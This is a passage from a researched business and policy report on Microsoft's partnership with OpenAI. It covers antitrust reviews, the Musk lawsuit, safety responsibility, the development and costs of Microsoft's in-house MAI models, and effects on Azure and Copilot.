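Three weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against Amazon and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports* (2026). TechSpot quoted an unnamed Microsoft insider as saying, "We know our contract, and we'll sue them if they breach it".

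The dispute concerned Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API. That right covered products OpenAI developed with other companies only if they used the API. OpenAI and Amazon were planning a "Stateful Runtime Environment", which would remember the earlier steps of a task, whereas a basic API request contains everything the model needs to answer it. OpenAI could argue that this was a new kind of product, outside the exclusivity. Microsoft could reply that agents running in it would still send requests to OpenAI's models, which Microsoft had paid to host. Microsoft executives reportedly thought the Amazon arrangement was unworkable, according to Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026).

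No court decided who was right. Microsoft took no legal action, and less than six weeks after the report it agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. Directions on Microsoft (2026), from a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, said the new agreement seemed to officially approve what was already happening.

OpenAI therefore won on the point in dispute. In return for giving way, Microsoft got concessions, including an end to its own revenue-share payments. Its exclusivity right was useful for bargaining, but a successful lawsuit to enforce it could have endangered a $50 billion investment in OpenAI. Microsoft owned about a quarter of OpenAI, which needed other investors' money to pay its Azure bills.

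### How the UK judged Microsoft's control

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023 because Microsoft's part in Altman's return suggested that it might have gained control of OpenAI. UK law recognises three levels of control, and the CMA can review a deal that moves a company to a higher level.

| Level | What the investor can do | The CMA's finding on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Material influence | Affect the other company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals | Yes, since 2019 |
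| De facto control | Decide that policy in practice, without a majority of votes | No |
| Legal control | Decide it through a controlling interest | Not at issue |

"Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategy and commercial aims. The officials looked at how the relationship worked in practice as well as at the contracts, and acknowledged that there was no "bright line" between the two lower levels.

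Microsoft admitted during the CMA's inquiry that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. The admission probably helped Microsoft, because the CMA had run out of time to review the 2019 deal and could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, which is harder to prove.

OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft did not even have material influence over it. By September 2024, it was describing Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs to its business and giving examples of how Microsoft had used it. By then, OpenAI wanted looser terms from Microsoft and stood to gain if the regulator was worried about Microsoft. The internal documents are better evidence than either account, and the CMA concluded from them that Microsoft had used its position to align OpenAI's plans with its own.

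In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control, so the CMA had no power to review the partnership. It stressed that this did not mean the partnership was harmless to competition. Its reasons for not finding control included OpenAI's success in raising money elsewhere and an agreement, then only six weeks old, that let OpenAI buy computing from others. The same test would give even less reason to find control today, since OpenAI can now use any cloud and has many more investors.

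### The American inquiries

The FTC's January 2025 staff report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI along with Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It did not conclude whether any of them was legal. The staff found that at least one cloud provider could advise its partner's executives and received advance notice of important decisions. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a new model through its own API until the model was available on its partner's cloud. The staff did not identify the companies in these cases, so these findings may not apply to Microsoft.

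BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that none of the companies had notified US antitrust agencies beforehand, because of how they had structured the deals. This was an advantage over buying a lab outright. Buying OpenAI would almost certainly have required a merger review, which could have taken many months and ended in a lawsuit.

The FTC has a separate, wider investigation of Microsoft, which continued after Andrew Ferguson became the agency's chair in 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In early 2026, the agency demanded information from at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). It wanted to know whether Microsoft was illegally monopolising parts of business computing with its cloud software and AI products, including Copilot. Microsoft's risk in that investigation comes from its power over its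 customers, so it could face the same questions if it had built all of Copilot's models itself.

### Musk v. OpenAI

In a 2024 lawsuit, Elon Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning a nonprofit into a business that made them rich, and that Microsoft had aided and abetted them. According to DW, he wanted about $150 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft, payable to the OpenAI nonprofit. He also wanted OpenAI to become a nonprofit again, which would have threatened the value of Microsoft's shares.

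The trial evidence gives only limited support to Musk's fear that Microsoft would control OpenAI. He testified that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 had convinced him that OpenAI was abandoning its mission. According to Quartz, he asked the court, "Do you really want Microsoft controlling digital superintelligence?" The evidence showed that Microsoft had paid for much of OpenAI's growth and worried about depending on it, but could not find out why the board had fired the chief executive.

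On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors took about two hours to reject Musk's claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that they found he had missed the three-year deadline for suing and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. They must have concluded that he could have sued before 2023.

That decision meant the jury did not need to consider whether Microsoft had aided a breach, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The verdict was advisory, which left the final ruling to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Musk said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

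Microsoft welcomed the verdict, but the jury had not cleared the company of helping to misuse a charity. If Musk won an appeal on the deadline, Microsoft could face that question again. A company that trains its own models does not run this risk. Microsoft ran it because it invested in a business that a nonprofit had created and its money helped that business outgrow its original structure.

### Who answers for safety?

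OpenAI decides how much safety work to do on its models. It told the CMA that it alone chose which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety and commercial products. The CMA likewise found that OpenAI was responsible for developing new technology under the contract. Microsoft can raise concerns in meetings with OpenAI's leaders, but it has no vote on whether a training run goes ahead.

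Microsoft chooses what it puts into its own products. It could decline to use an OpenAI model in Copilot, and its customers would reasonably blame it if a model it chose harmed them. But it now has less power to keep a risky model off the market. When OpenAI depended on Azure for all its computing, Microsoft could have seriously hindered a model's release by refusing to run it, if the contract allowed that. Since April 2026, OpenAI has been free to offer the same model through Amazon or Google.

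US regulators have also directed their questions at two labs in which Microsoft owns shares, OpenAI and Anthropic. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating both labs and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In October the FTC subpoenaed the two labs for records on AI safety incidents, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

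Leaving safety to OpenAI saves Microsoft work and perhaps some legal liability, but it does not protect Microsoft from the consequences of a failure. A serious accident at OpenAI could reduce the value of Microsoft's stake, interrupt its access to the models its products use, and lead governments to restrict the whole industry. Microsoft would have had little say in the decisions that caused the accident. If Microsoft built the model itself, it would bear all of the blame for an accident, but it could also delay the release.

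### What if OpenAI keeps its best models to itself?

Microsoft's licence is most valuable if OpenAI keeps releasing its strongest models, which is no longer certain. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at the two labs no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, which is much weaker than saying it plans to stop them.

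Microsoft appears to have a contractual right to at least some unreleased models. PPC Land reported that Microsoft's research rights cover models meant only for internal use or research. Those rights probably survived the April 2026 revision. According to the CMA, OpenAI must also disclose certain information to Microsoft, but the CMA removed the list of required disclosures from its published decision.

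Microsoft may have a right to a model that its engineers have never used or even seen. FTC staff found that cloud providers in partnerships like this one had access to their partners' model specifications and development methods. In at least one case the companies placed employees in each other's teams, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. The staff did not name the companies, but their findings make it likely that Microsoft learns a good deal about OpenAI's unreleased work. Public evidence doesn't establish that Microsoft can run OpenAI's strongest internal models today.

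Even full access might be of limited commercial use. If OpenAI withheld a model because it was dangerous, Microsoft could hardly add it to products such as Word. It is also unclear whether the research rights would let Microsoft sell such a model. The Azure-first rule would not help, since it applies only to products that OpenAI releases. Microsoft's researchers could still learn from the model and its training methods, but only until 2030 or AGI.

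Microsoft would gain indirectly if OpenAI used a powerful internal model to develop better and safer ones for sale. The licence would cover those products through 2032, and Microsoft would benefit from any profit through its shares. Microsoft would lose more if OpenAI earned money from an internal model without offering it to customers, for instance by using it to make discoveries or run its own businesses. Microsoft would then own about a quarter of a very successful company, but its products would run on OpenAI's second-best models. As a minority shareholder, it could not order OpenAI to release the better ones.

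## What has Microsoft built in-house, and how good is it?

If OpenAI kept its best models to itself, Microsoft would have to rely more on its own, which have improved quickly. In 2023, Microsoft's best-known language models were small ones from its research arm. By October 2026, it had trained a base model that predicts text about as well as the one behind GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model. OpenAI has since moved further ahead, and the in-house models Microsoft sells compete mostly on price.

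### Small models with a large teacher

Microsoft Research released the first Phi model in June 2023. It had 1.3 billion parameters, very few even then, and wrote short Python programs. The researchers thought a small model could do well if they chose its training text carefully. They trained it on code selected for its teaching value, along with textbook-style lessons and exercises generated by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model.

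Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, followed in December 2024. GPT-4o generated much of its training text, but Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on some maths and science tests. It was much weaker at recalling facts, because a small model has less room to store them.

The Phi models suited jobs where cost or speed mattered more than knowledge, and some could run on a phone. They did little to reduce Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI, because Microsoft needed OpenAI's models to write the lessons they were trained on.

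### Hiring Inflection's staff

In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up he had co-founded two years earlier. Suleyman had also co-founded DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014. He took charge of a new division, Microsoft AI, which ran the consumer version of Copilot and Bing. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, most of it for a licence to Inflection's models.

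Inflection's researchers had trained large language models from scratch, which few people outside the frontier labs had done. Microsoft had good reason to want such a team of its own, because OpenAI had come close to losing nearly all its employees four months before the deal. The deal cost Microsoft about 5% of what it has paid into OpenAI.

As with OpenAI, Microsoft got people and technology from Inflection without buying the company. The CMA still treated the hiring as a merger, and cleared it in September 2024. But it later found that it could not review the much larger OpenAI partnership.

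### A few months behind

Suleyman did not try to match OpenAI at first. In April 2025 he told CNBC that Microsoft would build "off-frontier" models, three to six months behind the best ones, because it was cheaper to let others go first.

A lab that follows the leader can see which methods worked and skip many of the experiments that failed. It also benefits from newer chips and better training methods. If the computing needed to reach a given level of quality falls by two-thirds a year, a lab that waits six months needs about 42% less than the leader did.

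Microsoft was unusually well placed to follow, because it could sell OpenAI's latest models to customers who wanted the best and use its own for easier requests. It also had little choice, because its contract barred it from pursuing AGI without OpenAI until October 2025.

Microsoft's first large in-house model, MAI-1-preview, came out in August 2025. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *MAI-1*, a reference page on the model. It ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several smaller labs had higher-ranked models, so Microsoft was following less closely than Suleyman had hoped.

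### Why Microsoft then aimed at the frontier

In November 2025, shortly after the revised contract allowed it to pursue AGI alone, Microsoft set up a superintelligence team under Suleyman. Microsoft AI called the goal "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced systems that remain subordinate to human purposes, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. Ehsan (2026), in *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*, reported that Suleyman later told staff Microsoft had been "set free" to pursue its own frontier ambitions.

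The new contract explains the timing, but Microsoft still had to decide that building frontier models was worth the extra money. Staying a few months behind is a good policy only while another company will sell Microsoft the best models on acceptable terms. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models ends in 2032, and its access to OpenAI's research methods ends by 2030. A frontier team takes years to build, so Microsoft could not wait until the licence was about to expire.

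Microsoft could have turned to another supplier instead of building its own models. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* described the June 2026 launch of Microsoft's first reasoning model as a declaration that the company would not replace a difficult dependence on OpenAI with a similar one on Anthropic. In August, Ali Farhadi, who by then led the superintelligence team, told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that self-sufficiency was its long-term mission.

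Suleyman's forecast also makes following the leading lab look less attractive. In *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026), Suleyman expected the computing used to train frontier models to grow a thousandfold in three years, or tenfold a year. At that rate, a lab six months behind the leader would train with less than a third as much computing. If capability keeps rising with computing, that delay would leave the follower with a noticeably worse product.

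### How Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1

On 2 June 2026 Microsoft launched seven in-house models, some of them updates of earlier ones. The most important was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word), whereas a conventional "dense" model uses all of them. It has layers that contain many small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and the model combines their outputs. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, so nobody decides in advance what each expert will handle.

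In MAI-Thinking-1, the router picks 8 of 512 experts for each token. The model has about 1 trillion parameters but uses 35 billion of them at a time, so it needs roughly as much computing per token as a dense model with 35 billion parameters. It needs enough memory for the full trillion, because the next token may go to any of the experts. The experts are spread over many chips, which have to exchange data constantly. If too many tokens go to one expert, the other chips have to wait.

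Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report, sets out the training in unusual detail:

1. **Pre-training.** Microsoft AI trained a base model, MAI-Base-1, on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers and news. It used about 8,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.
2. **Mid-training.** The base model then learned from another 3.55 trillion tokens with more science, maths and code. By the end it could handle 256,000 tokens at once, or about 600 pages.
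3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model attempted tasks and received feedback on its answers over thousands of rounds. Microsoft AI trained three specialist versions this way: one for science and maths, one for coding and using software tools, and one for being helpful and safe.
4. **Consolidation.** It combined the specialists' abilities in a single model.

Microsoft AI used no text written by language models in pre-training and did not use distillation, which means training on the outputs of other companies' models. Distillation is a quick way to catch up, and the Phi researchers had relied on something close to it. Microsoft AI argues that abilities acquired this way are harder to steer and less robust, which limits how far later training can improve them. The company may also have had a legal reason, since a model trained without OpenAI's outputs is less likely to fall under the computing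 limits in Microsoft's contract.

The team still chose OpenAI's public tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because it fitted Microsoft's existing tools.

Many changes that help a small model make little difference to a large one. Microsoft AI therefore tested new designs on a "ladder" of models of increasing size, starting with one that had 365 million active parameters. For each design, its researchers fitted a curve to the results:

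*L* = *A* × *C*^(−*α*) + *E*

Here *L* is the model's prediction error on text it has not seen, *C* is the computing used to train it, and *A*, *α* and *E* are constants. As *C* grows, the error falls towards *E* but never below it. The researchers used the curve to work out a new design's efficiency gain, which is the computing the old design would need to match the new one's error, divided by the computing the new one used. If a new design reaches some error with 10 units of computing and the old one would need 25, the gain is 2.5.

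They also calculated the gain in time, which sometimes gave a different answer. For example, putting experts in every layer instead of every other layer took about as many operations to reach a given error but 22% to 37% more time, so they alternated expert layers with dense ones. A few months later, after improving the software that runs the experts, Microsoft AI reversed that choice.

### How MAI-Thinking-1 compared with its rivals

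| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Make changes to real software projects | 52.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Solve programming-contest problems | 87.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Solve problems from a US school maths contest | 97.0% |
| AIME 2026 | The same, with the next year's problems | 94.5% |

The maths scores are high but no longer distinguish strong models. MAI-Thinking-1 came third in Microsoft's comparison on AIME 2025, a school maths contest, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. At a score of 97%, a model's rank may depend on a single problem.

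The coding result is more informative. Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI-Thinking-1*, calls the model competitive on SWE-Bench Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and more expensive Anthropic model. But Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* took the other models' scores from their respective sources, so small differences may come from how each company ran the test, such as how many steps it allowed or what tools it gave the model.

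Microsoft also compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-priced model. Independent raters on Surge, a platform that supplies people to judge AI output, saw an answer from each model without knowing which had written it. The tasks included single requests and longer conversations. The raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 for overall quality.

Hiding the models' names removes bias towards a familiar brand, and ordinary requests are closer than contest maths to what Copilot's users want. But raters also respond to style and can miss mistakes in a confident answer, so winning such a test is weaker evidence that a model can do difficult work. Microsoft AI itself described the model only as "among the strongest models of similar size", which was a big improvement on 13th place but still short of the frontier.

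### MAI-Base-2

Microsoft AI (2026) announced its next base model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses 80 billion for each token, so a dense model of the same total size would need 35 times as much computation per token. Microsoft AI trained it on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

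By then, Microsoft AI had found a way to spread work more evenly among the experts. The expert layers now used 35% of the chips' computing capacity, up from 24%, which made it practical to put experts in every layer. The team also switched to Muon, a newer method for deciding how much to adjust each parameter during training.

By Microsoft AI's measurements, MAI-Base-2 is 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficient as MAI-Base-1, depending on the test. Microsoft AI also reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, a leading Chinese open-weight model, needed 4.2 to 12.3 times as many operations as MAI-Base-2 to reach comparable results. Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 took a twelfth of the computation of a DeepSeek model, which is the top of that range. MAI-Base-2 beat every open-weight model that Microsoft AI evaluated on its held-out tests, including Chinese models from the Kimi and Qwen families.

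Efficiency gains of this size in a few months help to explain both of Suleyman's positions. They show why waiting saves money, but Microsoft achieved at least some of them through engineering that a company that only licensed models would not have learned to do. It used part of the saving for a larger model instead of a cheaper one, as a lab trying to catch up would.

### What did the training run cost?

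Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training MAI-Base-1 therefore took about 6 × 35 billion active parameters × 33.55 trillion tokens, or 7 × 10^24 operations.

If MAI-Base-2 also learned from 30 trillion tokens, its training took about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. The true figure is probably higher. Microsoft AI says in its technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 that its main training runs typically use 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter. For MAI-Base-2, that would be 40 trillion to 80 trillion tokens, which would take 1.9 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

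The hardware also points to a higher figure. A GB200 chip can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 16,000 of them running at full speed for 38 days could do about 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The estimate of 1.4 × 10^25 would mean Microsoft used only 11% of the chips' capacity, which would be low for a company that had just made its training more efficient.

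The cost is easier to estimate from chip time than from the number of operations. Running 16,000 chips for 38 days takes 14.6 million chip-hours, which would cost between $44 million and $88 million at an assumed rental price of $3 to $6 per chip-hour. If the run needed only 1.4 × 10^25 operations and the chips ran at 35% of capacity, it would have cost between $14 million and $27 million, but it would also have finished in about 12 days rather than 38.

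Even $88 million is only 0.25% of the $35.6 billion that Microsoft spent on research and development in fiscal 2026. The comparison is loose because that total covers everything from Windows to Xbox, and the run took place in fiscal 2027.

The final run is also only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Microsoft also had to pay for the ladder of test models, failed experiments, licensed data, reinforcement learning and highly paid researchers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final runs of models it released. If Microsoft spent ten times as much on experiments as on the final run, the computing for MAI-Base-2 would still have cost less than $1 billion.

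Microsoft also needed access to the chips. If each one costs $50,000, including its share of the networking and other equipment, 16,000 cost $800 million. Microsoft can rent them out or use them for Copilot after training ends, so only part of that sum should be charged to one model. But while computing is scarce, each month of training means lost Azure sales, and the chips' market rental price is a fair measure of that cost.

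Frontier labs spend far more in total. OpenAI's costs were roughly $21 billion in the September 2026 quarter, a rate that exceeds Microsoft's annual research budget in less than two quarters. Much of that money goes on running ChatGPT, so the gap in research spending is smaller. Microsoft has shown that it can train a good base model for a modest sum, but not yet that it can keep up with a lab that repeatedly trains good base models and spends heavily on everything after pre-training.

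### Did Microsoft beat OpenAI's model?

Suleyman told employees in October that MAI-Base-2 outperformed the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, codenamed Spud, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), which relayed a Business Insider report, Microsoft compared the models privately by testing how well each understood and predicted patterns in information, and used technical information it held about OpenAI's models.

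Few other companies could have made this comparison, because outsiders normally see only the finished product and have to guess how much computing went into it. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI therefore helps it judge its own models and perhaps decide which research to pursue.

MAI-Base-2's lower computing use is less surprising than it sounds, because a later model should need less computing to reach the same level, as Suleyman had argued in 2025. OpenAI must have finished Spud before Microsoft finished MAI-Base-2, since GPT-5.6 was already on sale. The result shows that Microsoft's methods are good by the standards of autumn 2026, but not that they are four times as efficient as OpenAI's current methods.

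In November, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that labs compare their base models by perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, and use it to set shared safety standards. He also published figures for OpenAI's models. Suleyman replied the same day with Microsoft's results on OpenAI's test text.

To calculate the score, a lab gives the model real text and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

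log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*

*N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A perfect predictor would score zero. The table's figures come from *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026). The last column converts each score into a typical probability (a geometric average), assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
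|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model behind mathematics breakthroughs | About 0.76 | 47% |

These seemingly small differences span the full range from the first version of ChatGPT to models that solve open problems in mathematics. Microsoft had chosen OpenAI's tokenizer, so the models predict the same units of text and their scores per token are comparable.

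Suleyman said that 0.819 put MAI-Base-2 "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, a milder claim than the one he had made to his staff. Both claims could be true, because the October comparison used different tests, but it is safer to conclude that the two models are about equally good.

OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. The gap between MAI-Base-2 and the best OpenAI figure in the table is about 0.06, the same as the gap between Microsoft's two base models. Microsoft would need another improvement as large as its last one to reach OpenAI's current level. That could be harder, because each further reduction in error takes more computing than the one before.

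Perplexity also measures only the base model, which a lab then has to turn into a product through reinforcement learning and other post-training. Microsoft was still post-training MAI-Base-2 in October and had not given a release date or price. In mid-November its website still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its reasoning model.

OpenAI had meanwhile replaced the model Suleyman chose for his comparison. It released GPT-6 Astra in September and reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Judging by the finished models customers can buy, Microsoft is still several months behind, and probably further behind than it was aiming to be in 2025.

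### Replacing partners' models

An in-house model can be useful to Microsoft without being the best, because most requests to an office assistant are fairly simple, such as summarising a meeting or rewriting an email. In July 2026 Microsoft moved some features of its apps to MAI models. Ehsan reported that on that month's earnings call, Hood described using a wider range of models as "a margin improvement opportunity".

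Ehsan said that when Microsoft answers a query with its own model, it keeps the margin it would otherwise pay a partner. This is true of Anthropic's models, which Microsoft has to buy, but less true of OpenAI's, because since April Microsoft has paid OpenAI no share of the revenue it earns from them. When Microsoft replaces an OpenAI model, it saves mainly by using less computing power.

That saving can still be large. Answering a request takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 5 billion active parameters needs about a seventh as much computation as one with 35 billion. MAI-Code-1-Flash, one of the June models, has 5 billion. Microsoft built it for GitHub Copilot, its programming assistant, and Microsoft AI described it as comparable to Anthropic's small Haiku model but cheaper.

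Microsoft can also design its models to suit its own hardware. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) reports that running MAI models on Maia 200, Microsoft's own chip, gave a further 1.4-fold improvement in performance per watt, so the same work would take about 29% less electricity. Microsoft could adapt the chip to OpenAI's models too, since it has their weights, but it cannot ask OpenAI to change a model's design to suit Maia.

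Owning its models also gives Microsoft more freedom in what it sells. It plans to license MAI-Base-2's weights to trusted partners and already lets customers adapt MAI models to their work. A hospital group or a bank could get a model that fits its tasks without waiting for OpenAI to offer one.

Microsoft put most of the emphasis on price when it launched seven more models on 17 November. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) included these comparisons:

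- MAI Code 2 reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.
- It reaches 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price.
- MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on CyberGymE2E, a security benchmark, at less than 2% of the cost per task.

Percentages like these depend heavily on the test. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) questioned what the 5% figure omits and pointed to a "cliff" in the model's results on another coding test, SWE-Atlas. A model can nearly match a stronger rival on routine tasks but fall well behind on harder ones, which are often the tasks a customer would pay most to automate.

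A model that performs 96% as well as a rival can still be expensive to use if its mistakes are costly. Suppose the stronger model completes 80% of coding tasks and costs $2 a task, the cheaper one completes 76.8% (96% of 80%) and costs $0.10 a task, and an engineer has to redo every failed task.

| Cost of redoing a failed task | Average cost, stronger model | Average cost, cheaper model |
|---|---|---|
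| $10 | $4.00 | $2.42 |
| $50 | $12.00 | $11.70 |
| $100 | $22.00 | $23.30 |

In this example, a model that costs 95% less saves a customer very little when a failure costs $50, and loses the customer money when a failure costs $100. The cheaper model is clearly better only for tasks where failures are cheap to fix.

Microsoft can therefore save money by moving its high-volume, low-risk features to MAI models, as it has begun to do. It still needs a partner's model for difficult work, at least until it has turned MAI-Base-2 into a finished product and customers have tried it.

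## How has the arrangement changed Microsoft's place in AI markets?

OpenAI's models have helped Microsoft most where it already had customers. Azure is growing faster, and Copilot is selling to companies that already pay for Office. Microsoft started out weak in consumer search and chat, and it gained little there despite having OpenAI's technology before its rivals. In coding, it had an early lead that OpenAI and Anthropic have since challenged.

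### Azure

Azure's revenue grew 41% in fiscal 2026 and passed $100 billion for the first time. Microsoft reports that sales of server products and cloud services rose by $31.0 billion, nearly all from Azure, which implies Azure's revenue grew from about $75 billion to about $106 billion. Microsoft first published Azure's revenue for a single quarter in October 2026 (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*).

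Azure's share of the cloud market has changed less than this growth suggests. Most outside estimates for 2022 to 2025 put Microsoft between a fifth and a quarter of world spending on cloud infrastructure, behind Amazon at around 30%. Microsoft told investors in October 2025 that Azure had taken share again (BitcoinMiningStock, *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*). The trend is hard to read because Microsoft moved some security and analytics subscriptions out of its Azure figure in August 2024, which lowered later estimates. Rival clouds were also growing quickly because AI companies were buying computing wherever they could find it.

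A large part of Azure's recent growth comes from OpenAI's spending. OpenAI paid Microsoft roughly $8 billion for computing in the September 2026 quarter, or about 24% of Azure's revenue. Microsoft has not published what OpenAI paid a year earlier. If the payments have risen in a straight line since then, they would have started at about $3.6 billion a quarter, including perhaps $2.9 billion for computing. OpenAI would then have accounted for $5.1 billion of the $10.8 billion increase in Azure's quarterly revenue. Azure's sales to everyone else would have grown by about 29%, which is still fast for a business of that size.

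On the October 2026 earnings call, Nadella said that relying on "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you" is "not a business, as far as I'm concerned". CRN (2026), a trade news site, interpreted this as criticism of other cloud providers. Microsoft has a broader range of customers than some of them, but one customer probably accounted for nearly half of the growth Microsoft reported that day.

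It is harder to tell how many other customers chose Azure because it had OpenAI's models. In the spring of 2026, Microsoft's AI revenue from customers other than OpenAI was running at $11 billion to $13 billion a year, including Copilot. Direct sales of AI models to Azure customers were therefore a small part of $106 billion, but they are growing quickly. Foundry, the Azure service for building software on AI models, has 100,000 customers, and Microsoft said in July that Foundry's revenue had more than doubled in a year.

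A company that comes to Azure for a model may also buy storage and databases there, since it is convenient to keep data near the software that uses it. The number of customers using both Foundry and Azure's PostgreSQL database rose 80% in a year. That is consistent with AI bringing in other business, but many of these companies may have been using the database before they added AI.

### Copilot at work

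Microsoft 365 Copilot went on general sale to large companies in November 2023. Herrera noted that it had a slow start, and for two years Microsoft avoided saying how many it had sold. Directions on Microsoft (2025) was still complaining about the lack of sales figures in October 2025.

Copilot's figures improved once Microsoft began to publish them. It had more than 20 million paid seats in March 2026, up 250% in a year, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Microsoft Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*, which implies about 6 million in March 2025. By June it had more than 30 million, or about 7% of the more than 450 million paying business users of Microsoft 365.

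Some of the new seats came from E7, a bundle Microsoft launched in the spring that combines Copilot with security software and tools for managing AI agents. Customers bought millions of E7 seats within two months of the launch. A company that buys the bundle may want only part of it, so a paid seat doesn't prove that anyone uses Copilot.

Microsoft's usage figures suggest that many people use Copilot. In July it said that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on a par with Outlook and Teams, and in October that daily users had risen more than fivefold in a year. But it did not update the seat count in October. Microsoft chooses which numbers to publish each quarter, so outsiders mostly see the favorable ones.

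In fiscal 2026, Microsoft's revenue from business subscriptions to Microsoft 365 grew 17%, while the number of subscribers grew 6%. Revenue per subscriber therefore rose about 10%, which Microsoft attributes to Copilot and to E5, an older premium package. Through Copilot, OpenAI's technology has helped Microsoft charge existing customers more.

Copilot can be compared only roughly with ChatGPT and Claude. OpenAI announced in November 2025 that it had more than 7 million paid workplace seats. Judging by later figures, Copilot had about twice as many at the time. Seats are a poor measure of Anthropic's position because much of its business use is through the API, which is billed by usage. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in the AI race, largely because of its early focus on business customers. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, was able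 to grow among these customers even though Microsoft had been selling to them for decades.

Amazon is also entering this market by developing AWS Quick, which will handle documents, spreadsheets and presentations, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Revenue Rises 19% to $92.3 Billion as Azure Growth Hits 48%* (2026).

### GitHub Copilot and the coding agents

The OpenAI partnership's first successful product was GitHub Copilot, a coding tool. GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where programmers store and share code, previewed it in 2021. Copilot used an OpenAI model to suggest the next few lines as a programmer typed, and for a time it had little serious competition.

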